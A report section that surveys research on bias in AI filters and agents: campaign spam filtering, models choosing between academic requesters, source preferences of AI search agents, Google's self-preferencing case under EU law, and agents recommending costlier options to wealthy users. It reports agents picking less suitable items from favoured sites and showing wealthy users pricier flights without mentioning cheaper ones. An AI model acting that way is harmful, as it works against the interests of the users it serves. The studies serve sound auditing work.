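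Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between 30 June and 15 September 2025. They had fallen 83% on Outlook alone from February to April. Economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimate that filtering in these two periods deprived Republicans of 142,126 expected first-time donations, worth $117 million.

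The estimate works out to about $820 for each missing donation, which is a lot for a first gift by email, so it may include money that the same donors would have given later. First-time donors are also the people a campaign is most likely to reach through a bought list, so some of the lost money may have depended on mail that a spam filter is supposed to stop. And if donations fell on all three services at once, a political decision inside Google can't fully explain the drop.

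Google has changed its rules for campaign email. Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation* records that the company tried a Verified Sender Program from September 2022 to January 2023. Google says the RNC never signed up. A new version began on 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections. Candidates, parties and political committees register the domain they send from and must keep their spam rate below 0.3%, which Google measures over 14 days, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*.

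Accounts differ on what campaigns get in return. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report says the program makes it easier to bypass the spam filter, and a Democratic strategist it quotes calls it a "VIP lane". But *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (Cocito, 2026), written for a company that sells campaign software, says verified mail still goes through the filter and isn't guaranteed to reach the inbox.

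The program could provide a better test than any so far. All verified senders have proved their identity and have few complaints. If Gmail still sent much more verified Republican mail than verified Democratic mail to spam, neither unproven identity nor frequent complaints would explain the gap. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet.

A paired test would be cleaner still. Iqbal and colleagues say that ideally both parties would send the same emails, which they couldn't arrange. A researcher could instead register pairs of new domains, give them the same sending history, and send appeals from them that differ only in the party named. This would show whether the filter reacts to party in the text, but not how Gmail treats real campaigns' domains, because only Google has the records of their reputation and of the complaints against them.

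### Five models answer a professor's email

A spam filter classifies each message separately, so in principle every campaign's mail could pass. A list of priority emails has room for only a few, and an experiment with language models suggests that such a limit can make a model's preferences affect its choices when they otherwise would not.

AlDahoul, Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who receives requests from other researchers for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot, each model received one realistic email at a time, from someone in either a richer or a poorer part of the world. All the models approved every request.

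AlDahoul and colleagues then allowed only one requester to succeed. Each prompt described two people of the same academic rank, one from a country in the Global North and one from the Global South, a loose term for mostly poorer countries. They used 2,560 pairs of countries and put each pair in both orders. The models now had clear preferences:

| Model | How often it chose the requester from the Global South |
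|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% |

The three large models mostly favoured people from low-income countries. They chose requesters from Rwanda and Uganda nearly every time, but chose those from Qatar or Saudi Arabia, which the classification also puts in the Global South, much less often. When the two requesters' countries had the same income, the large models' preference for the South was weak or absent. The two small models favoured the North regardless of income.

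The experiment that inspired this one found that real academics were less likely to send paywalled articles to requesters with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to those with German names. The large models tended to show the opposite preference. Some professors would approve of an assistant that favors people with fewer resources, and others would rather it judge the project, but both would want to know which rule it was using.

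Academic rank also affected the models' choices. When the models chose among an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor, most models favoured the PhD candidate. GPT-4o did so in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. Claude favoured tenured professors when the request was for a CV.

Some of the choices had little to do with need or merit. For paywalled articles, Llama chose the Southern requester at most 14% of the time when that person came second, but at least 71% of the time when they came first. Gemma often seems to have mistaken the country of Georgia for the American state, and in 40% of those cases it justified choosing the Georgian by saying they were close to the university. Claude sometimes refused to choose, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality was discriminatory. It refused 5.7% of the time when the Northern requester came first and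 1.0% when the Southern requester did.

The pilot could miss all this. Suppose a model scores one person's request at 0.90 and another's at 0.89. If every request above 0.5 passes, both people get the article. If only one person can get it, the first person gets it every time. An auditor who tested the model on single requests would find that it treats both people equally.

Gmail's AI Inbox, which ranks people partly by how often the user writes to them, has to make the same kind of choice whenever it has more candidates than it can highlight. If it can highlight ten of 100 emails, small preferences won't matter for an urgent message from the user's boss or an obvious advertisement, but they will decide between emails close to tenth place. A stranger's request for help, like the student's email to a busy professor in the section on Gmail, is likely to be among these. The effect of a preference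 in a real inbox should therefore be between its effect in the pilot, which was zero, and its effect in the contest for a single place.

The experiment can't show where a request would rank in a real inbox. The scarcity was artificial, because a professor can send the same article to two people. The models also had almost no information about the requesters except their rank and country, whereas a real email contains a question, a name and perhaps a previous conversation, any of which might outweigh nationality. AlDahoul and colleagues also can't say why the large and small models behaved differently, because the models differ in training data and safety training as well as size. A more realistic test would place the same request among a hundred ordinary emails, change only the sender's country, and count how often the request ranked in the top ten.

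## Which sources AI search agents pick and pass over

Search agents favour some websites, just as the models that played a professor favoured requesters from some countries when they had one article to give away. If an agent finds two equally suitable hotel rooms, one on Booking.com and the other on Agoda, it is more likely to show the user the one on Booking.com. This tendency to select items from some sources over equally good items from others is called a source preference.

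Two studies from 2026 measured which sources AI search agents pick and pass over. One put different names on the same text, and the other followed agents through real searches.

### The same text under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six companies on three tasks:

- **News.** The model played an editor and chose which of two articles on the same event met higher journalistic standards.
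- **Research.** It chose a paper for a university reading list from two paraphrases of the same title and abstract, each labelled with a different journal or conference.
- **Shopping.** It chose between two listings with the same name, price and description on different shopping sites.

The content was equivalent, so a model that judged only the content should have chosen each source about half the time, but the larger models often favored some sources over others. Their preferences were strongest among news outlets. Some of the smallest models had almost no preferences. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, treated all 70 shopping sites alike.

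Models with strong preferences mostly agreed about which sources were better. Khan and colleagues suggest this may be because companies train their models on much the same web text. Later training matters too, since two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences.

Many of the models' preferences depended sensibly on the subject. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries.

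Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given its full name, but 53% of the time when given its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models also often treated an outlet differently depending on whether they were given its age or the equivalent founding year.

A model's stated preferences were a poor guide to its choices. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers on X, but when it chose between articles, it gave more weight to high follower counts. Its choices are better evidence of its preferences than its own description, as with Mr. Gates and his human interest stories.

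### Left, centre and right

Khan and colleagues also used real articles from AllSides, a website that puts left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event side by side. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article of each kind and picked the one it would publish.

Showing the models the outlets' names substantially changed which articles they chose. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they tended to keep choosing articles with those outlets' names even when the researchers had attached the names to other articles. A right-leaning article was therefore more likely to be chosen when it was labelled as coming from a left-leaning outlet than when it carried its real outlet's name. Some of the bias against right-leaning articles was present without the names, and showing them strengthened it.

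*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* found that ChatGPT and Claude (2025) cited mostly left-leaning outlets, such as The New York Times and CNN, when checking claims. This could reflect a political preference for those outlets' views, but the swapped labels suggest the models may instead rate the outlets as better journalism and would accept different views from them.

Khan and colleagues tested one simple explanation of how that might happen by counting how often outlets' names appeared in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News often appeared with the phrase but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

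### Measuring preferences in real searches

Real search results usually differ in more than their source. If an agent picks Walmart more often than eBay, Walmart may simply have had the better product or appeared higher on the page. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had to separate these effects from a preference for the source itself. They gave 12 agent models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers. For each request, the agent wrote its own search query, received up to ten results with a title, an extract and a web address, and chose as many as it thought worth showing.

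The researchers then compared the results in four steps:

1. An AI judge read each title and extract, with the site's name removed, and decided which of the user's requirements the result met. It agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.
2. The researchers paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. A lamp that was black and cost under $30 could be paired only with another lamp shown to be both.
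3. They showed the agent the same list repeatedly, moving every result along one place each time, until each had appeared in every position. A list of eight results needed eight runs.
4. They compared the paired results at the same position. If the agent chose the Walmart lamp when it was third, but not the eBay lamp when that was third, Walmart won that comparison.

A site's preference score is how often it wins against an average site minus how often it loses. Suppose in 100 comparisons an agent chooses only the Walmart item 36 times, only the average site's item 16 times, and both or neither 48 times. Walmart's score is 36 − 16, or +20 percentage points.

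Counting wins and losses directly would be unfair, because sites face different rivals. A shop that mostly competed with Facebook posts would look better than one that mostly competed with Amazon. Song and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates a strength for every site from all the comparisons together, much as a chess rating allows for the strength of a player's opponents. If an average site has strength 1 and another site has strength w, the score is

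score = (w − 1) / (w + 1 + ν√w)

where ν is larger the more often the agent chooses both items or neither. With w = 2.25 and ν = 2, the three terms in the denominator are 2.25, 1 and 3. They add up to 6.25, which gives a 36% chance of a win, 16% of a loss and 48% of a tie, as in the example. Qwen3.5-27B's actual score for Walmart was also +20.

All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in every kind of search. The table lists some common sites with each one's lowest and highest score across the models.

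| User's request | Site | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Product | Target | 0 | +12 |
| Product | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Product | eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Product | YouTube | −35 | −12 |
| Hotel | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Hotel | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Hotel | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Academic paper | ACL Anthology, an archive of language research | +16 | +47 |
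| Academic paper | Medium, a blogging site | −26 | −5 |

The models largely agreed. Among the four most common sites in each kind of search, they split only on Amazon and eBay, which some models preferred and GPT-5.4-nano avoided.

The models' source preferences don't seem to favour the companies that made them. Gemini avoided YouTube, which Google owns, and Meta's Llama models avoided Facebook and Instagram. In both the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so these preferences may not weaken with new releases.

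### When the better item loses

A preference between equally good items does the user little harm. To test whether agents would pass over a better item, Song and colleagues compared pairs in which one item met all the requirements the other did, plus one more. They counted only the comparisons in which the agent chose exactly one of the two.

When both items came from sites the agent neither preferred nor avoided, it chose the less suitable one 19% of the time. When the less suitable item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, that rose to 68%. When the better item had the preferred site's name, the agent chose the less suitable one only 2% of the time. (These are medians across the models and types of search.)

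Suppose a user wants a hotel with a pool, parking, breakfast and a sea view. One site lists a hotel with all four, and another lists one with everything except the sea view. If the agent prefers the second site to the first, the user will more often see the hotel without the view.

Avoided sites usually affected the models' choices more than preferred sites did. In each kind of search, most models chose a less suitable item from a neutral site over a better one from an avoided site more often than they chose a less suitable item from a preferred site over a better one from a neutral site. The sites an agent avoids may therefore matter more than its favourites to a user worried about missed items.

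Agents could choose several results, and many comparisons ended with both items chosen or both left out, so the 68% figure doesn't mean that users lose the better item in 68% of searches. An item counted as "less suitable" if its title and extract showed it meeting one fewer requirement, so the hotel may have had a sea view that the extract didn't mention.

### What the name adds

Items matched by requirements can still differ in other ways. A Walmart page may be clearer than an eBay page, and an agent might prefer it for that reason. Song and colleagues therefore hid the web addresses and site names in the same lists of results and left everything else unchanged.

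Preferences weakened when the researchers hid the sites' names. Restoring the names raised scores by an average of 5.8 points for preferred sites and lowered them by 5.9 for avoided ones. The web address alone accounted for most of this change. Among the most common sites, typical scores were +15 for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones, so other differences between the items probably account for much of the preference.

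In a paired test, the researchers also swapped the web addresses of two matched items. Agents saw each item under both addresses and in both positions, and had to choose one. In the shopping searches, Llama 4 Maverick chose an item 82% of the time when it had the preferred site's address and 18% when it had the avoided site's. GPT-5.6-Luna's figures were 63% and 37%. The effect was smaller for hotels, where three of the 12 models showed no statistically clear effect.

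Having to choose one item can make a slight preference look strong, as with the professor's single article. The 82% figure shows that the address affected the choice, but it doesn't measure how much better a rival listing would have to be to overcome that effect.

### How an agent could learn to favour a site

A model could learn to prefer certain sources even if its training rewarded only good choices. Suppose one shop has the better product in 80% of training examples. The model can score well by comparing the products or by learning to pick that shop, and checking a shop's name is easier than comparing products.

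Song and colleagues tested this with invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, that the models could know nothing about. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products. In every pair, the rewarded answer was the product that met one more requirement, whichever shop's name it carried. Then they tested the models on products that met the same requirements:

| How often the better training product came from Kelto or another target shop | How often the trained models chose that shop between equal products |
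|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 20% | 25–29% |

The same method could weaken an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. Training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time reduced this to between 50% and 52%.

The experiment shows that training can create source preferences in this way, but it does not show that training created the preferences found in commercial models. A preference could also grow if a company trains its next agent on the choices of its current one, because the favoured sites will then appear more often among the good answers.

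Agents also have a reason to rely on a source's name when information is missing. In one example, a user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither the eBay nor the Walmart extract gave a price. The agent chose Walmart, partly because it assumed Walmart's price was more likely to be under $50.

When the researchers added the same suitable price to both listings, all five models they tested became less likely to choose the preferred shop. Tulu 3 8B's rate fell from 88% to 59%, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 96% to 94%. Guesses about price therefore explain a good part of the preference in some models but very little of it in others.

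### Instructions that work and instructions that don't

The two studies suggest that instructions can reduce source preferences, but not reliably. Khan and colleagues told models choosing AllSides articles to focus on the quality of the article and not be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources. This had little effect, and sometimes it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Song and colleagues report that one of the two prompts they tried reduced source preferences, while the other, which was more like Khan's, did not.

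| What the prompt told the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Not to be swayed by notions about news sources (Khan and colleagues) | Little change, sometimes a stronger preference |
| That the web address has no relation to price (Song and colleagues) | Preferred shop chosen between 1.1 points less and 1.3 points more often |
| That the avoided shop is usually cheap (Song and colleagues) | Preferred shop chosen 7 to 23 points less often |
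| To choose a seller by price (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48% |

In both studies, telling a model to disregard something failed, but giving it something else to act on worked. It is similarly hard to make a model ignore position on the page by telling it to. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop for shopping agents and found that an instruction to ignore position made no significant difference.

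One possible reason is that a model told to judge only quality is still shown the outlet's name, which may already have affected what it rates as high quality. When told to find the lowest price, it can compare figures instead.

In the prompt that worked, Song and colleagues told the model that the avoided shop was usually cheap, whether or not that was true, so they countered one assumption with another. The person writing such a prompt also has to know which shop the model avoids, and a user who knew that could ask for results from that shop instead.

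Better prompts may exist. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search for prompts that reduced the influence of outlets' names on tasks such as summarising news. Supplying the missing price is simpler, because it replaces a guess with a fact. An agent could find the price by opening the two product pages, but the agents in Song's experiment couldn't open them.

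### When reputation is good evidence

A careful person also considers a source's name when judging it. Someone choosing between a medical journal and an anonymous blog can't repeat the clinical trial, so the journal's reputation is part of the evidence. An agent that reads only an extract has even less information to judge by.

Song and colleagues' data support this defence: the sites that the models preferred tended to have more suitable items. Across the 20 most common sites in each model's searches, the correlation between a site's preference score and the average share of requirements its items met was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for academic papers.

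An agent can also make worse choices when it ignores where information comes from. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's engineers, who found that their early research agents consistently chose content farms, sites that publish pages designed to rank well in search, over authoritative but lower-ranked sources. Adding rules about source quality to the prompts helped. A reputation built over many years is harder to fake than a product description, which a seller can easily rewrite to make an agent more likely to pick the product. Allouah and colleagues found that such rewriting raised products' market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 points.

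Reputation explains the medical journal's 96% and 19% well, since its name is strong evidence about a health paper and weak evidence about a computer vision paper. It also explains why an agent would guess that Walmart's unlisted price was low. Suppose a shopper wants a shirt under $50, and 90% of shirts at one shop and 60% at another meet that limit. If neither shop lists a price, the first shop's shirt is more likely to qualify. If the second shop lists its shirt at $40, that shirt certainly qualifies, and the first shop's 90% is no longer a reason to prefer its shirt on price.

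It may also explain some of the 68%. Among the 20 most common sites in the shopping searches, the six that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. A user who wants to buy a lamp may be better off with a shop's page that leaves out the lamp's colour than with a video that covers every requirement but doesn't sell the lamp. The AI judge counted only the stated requirements, which didn't usually include being able to buy the product on the page.

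This defence is weaker for sites that offer the same service. Agoda and Booking.com both sell hotel rooms, yet Agoda scored below zero with all 12 models and Booking.com scored above zero with all of them. Perhaps Booking.com is more reliable in ways that the extracts don't show. Song and colleagues don't report the 68% figure separately for pairs of booking sites, so we can't tell whether agents give up a better room for that reason.

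Several results have little to do with reputation. Associated Press Fact Check is equally reliable under its name and its X handle, and an outlet's age doesn't depend on how someone writes it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found another example when they gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. Most models trusted government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But repeating a less trusted source's information could reverse the preference, even though repetition by the same kind of weak source adds little evidence that a claim is true.

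Even a reasonable use of reputation can be unfair to a particular seller. If a small hotel lists an excellent room on a site with a poor reputation, an agent can pass over the room because of other hotels' listings, just as a careful candidate's emails could be judged by what other campaigns send through the same fundraising platform. The user also loses out if that room was the best one.

Users may also disagree with the reputation a model has learned for an outlet. They may have good reason to tell an agent to ignore outlets' names when they ask for news, such as wanting to know how the other side reports an event. In the AllSides test, that instruction mostly failed. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable, but they argue that users should be able to see and change them.

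### Switching to another agent

Someone who suspects that an agent is missing things might try a second one. This works best if the two agents make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each has a 70% chance of passing over a good hotel on a site it avoids. If their choices are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If they avoid the same sites and always make the same choice, the chance remains 70%, so the second agent finds nothing the first one missed and gives the user false reassurance.

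The agreement on sources suggests that many pairs of agents are closer to the second case. A user who moved from Gemini to DeepSeek in Song's experiment would have found that both favoured Walmart and Booking.com and avoided Facebook. If both models learned the same reputations from similar training text, their agreement is only weak evidence that the first agent had searched well, though the user might take it as confirmation.

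The models disagreed about some sites. GPT-5.4-nano avoided eBay (a score of −18), while GPT-5.6-Luna preferred it (+23). There were more disagreements in the academic searches, often about less common sites. For example, three models avoided Emergent Mind and six preferred it. Someone looking for a second opinion would do better to choose a model that prefers different sites from the first, but most people have no way of knowing which one does.

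Agents that agree about sites can still choose different products. Allouah and colleagues showed three models the same eight fitness watches. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of them, a Fitbit, 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also favoured different columns of the page. A user can also get a different selection from the same agent after its model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's choices changed substantially, and it switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row.

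Commercial agents also differ in where they search. The think tank FDD (2026) reports that Claude uses Brave's search engine and Gemini uses Google's index, while OpenAI has used a mixture of Bing and Google. Every agent in Song's experiment used the same search service, so the experiment could measure only how they chose among the results. An agent that uses another search engine might find a hotel that the first agent never found, but it could still pass over it.

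According to FDD, most major news publishers block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages, and many also charge readers. State media are often free and open, so models frequently send people there instead. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that a few outlets could gain disproportionate influence over what people see through AI search.

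Neither Khan's study nor Song's included a Claude model or GPT-6 Astra, which runs OpenAI's dots, so those models' preferences could differ. Until someone tests them, a user who wants a second opinion on a hotel could ask the same agent to search two or three named booking sites separately and show the best room from each. This takes longer, but the user can see if the agent left out a site.

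## Google Shopping and the risk that agents favour their operator

The source preferences in the previous section don't seem to serve the companies that built the models. But a company that runs an agent may also sell advertising, list hotels or take a commission on each purchase, and it then earns more when the agent passes over its rivals. Self-preferencing means that a gatekeeper favours its own products or partners over rivals that depend on it for visibility.

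The main European precedent is the Google Shopping case. In June 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €2.42 billion for using its search engine to favour its own comparison shopping service, where people compare prices from many online shops.

### How Google's own service reached the top

Google entered this market in Europe in 2004 with a service called Froogle, which did badly. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), its announcement of the fine, quotes an internal Google document from 2006: "Froogle simply doesn't work". From 2008 Google changed its search results in two ways:

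1. It showed its own comparison service at or near the top of the page whenever that service had results to offer.
2. It added criteria to its general ranking algorithms that pushed rival comparison services down. Those algorithms did not apply to its own service.

Even the highest-ranked rival then appeared, on average, on page four.

On desktop computers, about 95% of clicks on ordinary search results go to the ten results on the first page. The top result gets about 35% of all these clicks, and the first result on page two gets about 1%. When the top result moved to third place, it lost about half its clicks, which suggests that people click on top results partly because of their position and not only because they are the best ones.

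After the changes, visits to Google's service rose 45-fold in the UK, 35-fold in Germany and 19-fold in France. The service started small and online shopping was growing anyway, so the losses at rival sites are stronger evidence of the changes' effect. The European Commission found sudden drops in traffic of 85% at certain sites in the UK, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France, which other factors could not explain. Some of the sites regained part of their traffic, but none regained all of it.

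The Commission's evidence included internal documents, traffic and financial data, questionnaires to several hundred companies, and the results of about 1.7 billion searches. The Commission ordered Google to position and display rival services using the same processes and methods as for its own, and left Google to decide how.

### Google's defence

Google rejected the findings the same day. Project DISCO's *The Google Shopping Decision*, a commentary that takes Google's side, argues that no evidence showed Google singling out particular rivals. According to the commentary, the demotions came from general criteria, and a company should be free to choose its own ranking formula. It also argues that if a search engine improves and some rivals get hurt, that is normal competition.

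Google has a reasonable defence of the demotions by themselves. A rule that ranks pages lower if they mostly repeat what is on other sites will hurt comparison services, because they list other shops' products, and many users may prefer to go straight to the shop. But Google's own comparison service also listed other shops' products. If the rule was good for users, it is hard to see why Google's service should have been exempt.

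Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision or reduce the fine. That court rejected most of its case in 2021, and on 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's appeal and left the fine in place. The judges held that Google's conduct was discriminatory in the particular circumstances of this market and went beyond competition on the merits. They did not say that a dominant company may never treat its own products better than its competitors'.

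The case depended on Google's dominance, because a small search engine could legally have done what Google did. Google had more than 90% of the search market in most of the countries concerned. People can choose among at least five AI agents for their email, so a regulator might struggle to show that any one operator is dominant.

### The ban in the Digital Markets Act

The final judgment came 16 years after the conduct began. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to work faster by setting rules for large platforms in advance. The law calls these companies gatekeepers, a term it uses more narrowly than the rest of this report does, for companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their services to reach users.

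Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own services above similar ones from other companies because they are its own, or to favour them when it collects and indexes web pages. The Commission applies it by asking three questions, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*:

1. Does Google offer a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears in the search results?
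2. Do other companies offer similar services that also appear there?
3. Does Google treat its own service more favourably?

If the answers are all yes, Google has broken the rule. The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone lost traffic or money, and Google has to demonstrate that its compliance measures work.

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million under this article. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026) also covers a separate fine over Google's app store. The full decision, *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026), finds that Google favoured its own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games, including a version of solitaire that people can play on the results page.

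Google argued that a search engine may answer in any format, so these boxes were just search results. The Commission replied that a box is a separate service when users can do more in it than search, such as filtering hotels by date and price, or when Google fills it from a chosen pool of suppliers instead of searching the whole web. The Commission also does not regard it as equal treatment if rivals have to become Google's business partners to get equal prominence.

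Google had 60 days to comply, until 21 September by PPC Land's count. It could either give rivals the same prominence it gave itself or give up its own. Lilly (2026) reports in *Google Degrades European Search Results To Avoid Massive EU Fines* that Google was removing rich features from its European results. Google warned that this made search worse, but Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind the warning came from Google.

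After the changes, the Initiative for Neutral Search, a campaign group, searched for "things to do in Brussels" on 26 September and found Google's own carousel of travel adverts still at the top, as it had been in August 2024. *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that it was still there four days later. Januschewsky, a consultant to small businesses, suspects that Google keeps the favouritism that makes money and gives up the features whose loss it can blame on the EU, though one search is weak evidence for that.

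If the Commission decides that Google still doesn't comply, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. Google's parent company had a turnover of about €357 billion in 2025, so the penalties could reach about €49 million a day. At that rate, they would exceed the original fine of €2.42 billion in about 50 days.

The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the parts of Google Search that answer questions with a language model. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them, and in July the Commission said talks on this would continue. Email agents are further from being covered, because the Google services the Commission designated in 2023 included Search, Maps, Android and YouTube, but not Gmail or an AI assistant. The law does allow the Commission to designate virtual assistants, so it could add an AI assistant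 later.

### From a results page to an agent

Suppose an operator runs both an agent and a hotel-booking service, and a user asks the agent for a room in Brussels. The agent collects a list of rooms, which corresponds to Google's ranked results page, and might show the user three of them. A room ranked fourth is at least as hard to find as a site on page four of Google, because the user has no further pages to click through.

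The two mechanisms in the Google Shopping case could take several forms in an agent. The operator might instruct the agent to prefer sites with some feature that rivals happen to lack. It might train the agent on examples in which its own service usually had the better room. In Song's experiment, training of this kind was enough to make models favour an invented shop. Or the operator might connect the agent directly to its own service and leave the agent to find rivals through web search.

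The direct connection can favour the operator's service even without a rule about rivals. Rooms from the operator's service would arrive with prices, photographs and cancellation terms, while a rival's room would arrive as a two-line extract from a web page. An agent that compared them as fairly as it could would still often pick the operator's room, because it could confirm more of what the user wanted. This resembles Google's exemption of its own service from the general algorithms, in that the two kinds of room reach the agent by different routes and only the rival's route loses information.

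Rivals will find it harder to detect unfair treatment by an agent than by a search engine. When Google demoted rival comparison services, those services could see their visitor numbers collapse. A booking site that an agent passes over may record a visit by the agent and no booking, or nothing at all. Its traffic may also fall because people have stopped visiting booking sites themselves, so a drop would not show that the agent treated it unfairly.

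The photograph of the Brussels search was useful because anyone could repeat the search. An agent's answer is harder to check because it may depend on the user's inbox, on what the agent remembers about them, and on chance. An outsider could run the same request many times and count how often the agent chooses the operator's service. But if the agent should choose it half the time and instead chooses it 60% of the time, a test of 100 runs would barely detect the difference, because the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 runs the margin falls to about 3 points, but the result holds only for that request, that kind of user and that version of the model.

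A regulator with legal powers would be in a better position, because it could demand the agent's instructions, the examples in its training data and any logs of the rooms it retrieved but didn't show. These might reveal more than a search page ever did. But someone has to suspect a problem first. Rival services had good reason to complain about Google because they saw their traffic disappear, whereas a hotel that an agent never mentions may not know it is being left out.

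Article 6(5) would help with part of this, since it doesn't require proof of lost traffic, but the Commission would still have to show that the operator treated its own service better. The direct connection would also raise the question of partnership, because a rival that wanted its rooms listed with full details might have to supply them on the operator's terms.

### What agents do when they can see the user is rich

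An agent can also act against its user's financial interests when its operator has nothing to gain. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recommend flights, health insurance or computer science PhD programmes. Each agent searched a fixed catalogue of 200 options, such as flights from Denver to Chicago priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five.

The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex, who differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these five attributes had two levels, and the researchers used every combination, so every wealthy Alex had a poor counterpart with the same other four attributes. All 32 made the same requests, and the researchers compared the average price of the five recommendations for the wealthy and the poor.

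In some versions the agent could look up a profile of the user. In others it could learn about the user only from an inbox of ten emails, two for each trait that varied between users. Every user's emails had the same subject lines but different text. In the email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing", a wealthy user had capital gains of $847,000 and a poor one had wages of $31,400. The agents could recommend a flight without opening any of these emails.

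The table shows how much more expensive the recommended flights were for wealthy users, in dollars:

| What the agent could read | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines only | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Any two emails | 68 | 248 | 175 |
| All ten emails | 23 | 59 | 91 |
| The full profile | 107 | 198 | 177 |
| The profile without finances | −11 | 4 | 17 |

Two emails had more effect than ten because the agents could choose which to open. Gemini opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials, and no other information weakened their effect.

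Hiding the user's finances nearly removed the difference, but hiding other facts did not and sometimes widened it. For example, when GPT-5.5 couldn't see users' jobs, the gap in monthly insurance premiums rose from $122 to $171, perhaps because the model relied more on their finances.

These gaps do not show that the agents harmed anyone. A wealthy person who asks for "a flight" may well want a more comfortable one, and a human travel agent who knew the client would probably suggest it. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this, but they found that most of the difference came from more expensive recommendations for wealthy users. Compared with what an agent recommended when it knew nothing about the user, the recommended insurance cost $172 a month more for wealthy users and only $14 less for poor ones.

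The results are harder to defend when the user asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. The models seldom mentioned that cheaper flights existed, so a wealthy user who trusted the list would have thought a flight to Chicago cost a few hundred dollars. The gap between wealthy and poor users was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that capable models can mostly follow this instruction. Asking for a flight under $200 worked better, bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

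The invented users were either very well off or struggling, and a tax return made up a tenth of each inbox. Signs of wealth are less obvious in most real inboxes, though a real agent may also have months of memory to use. The study covered only single requests, so users had no chance to reply that the flights were too expensive.

The experiment shows how an operator could benefit from an agent that recommends expensive flights, even without instructing it to do so. An operator that took a 5% commission would earn $16.80 on a $336 ticket and $6.40 on a $128 ticket. It could truthfully say that it had never asked the agent to recommend expensive flights, and it would lose money by fixing the problem. The experiment isn't evidence of self-preferencing, however, because nobody had told these agents to sell more and no operator profited.

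### Advertising and commission

Some assistants already earn money from advertisers or shops. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said that labelled adverts would appear below the answers and would not influence them. The following month Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of adverts and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

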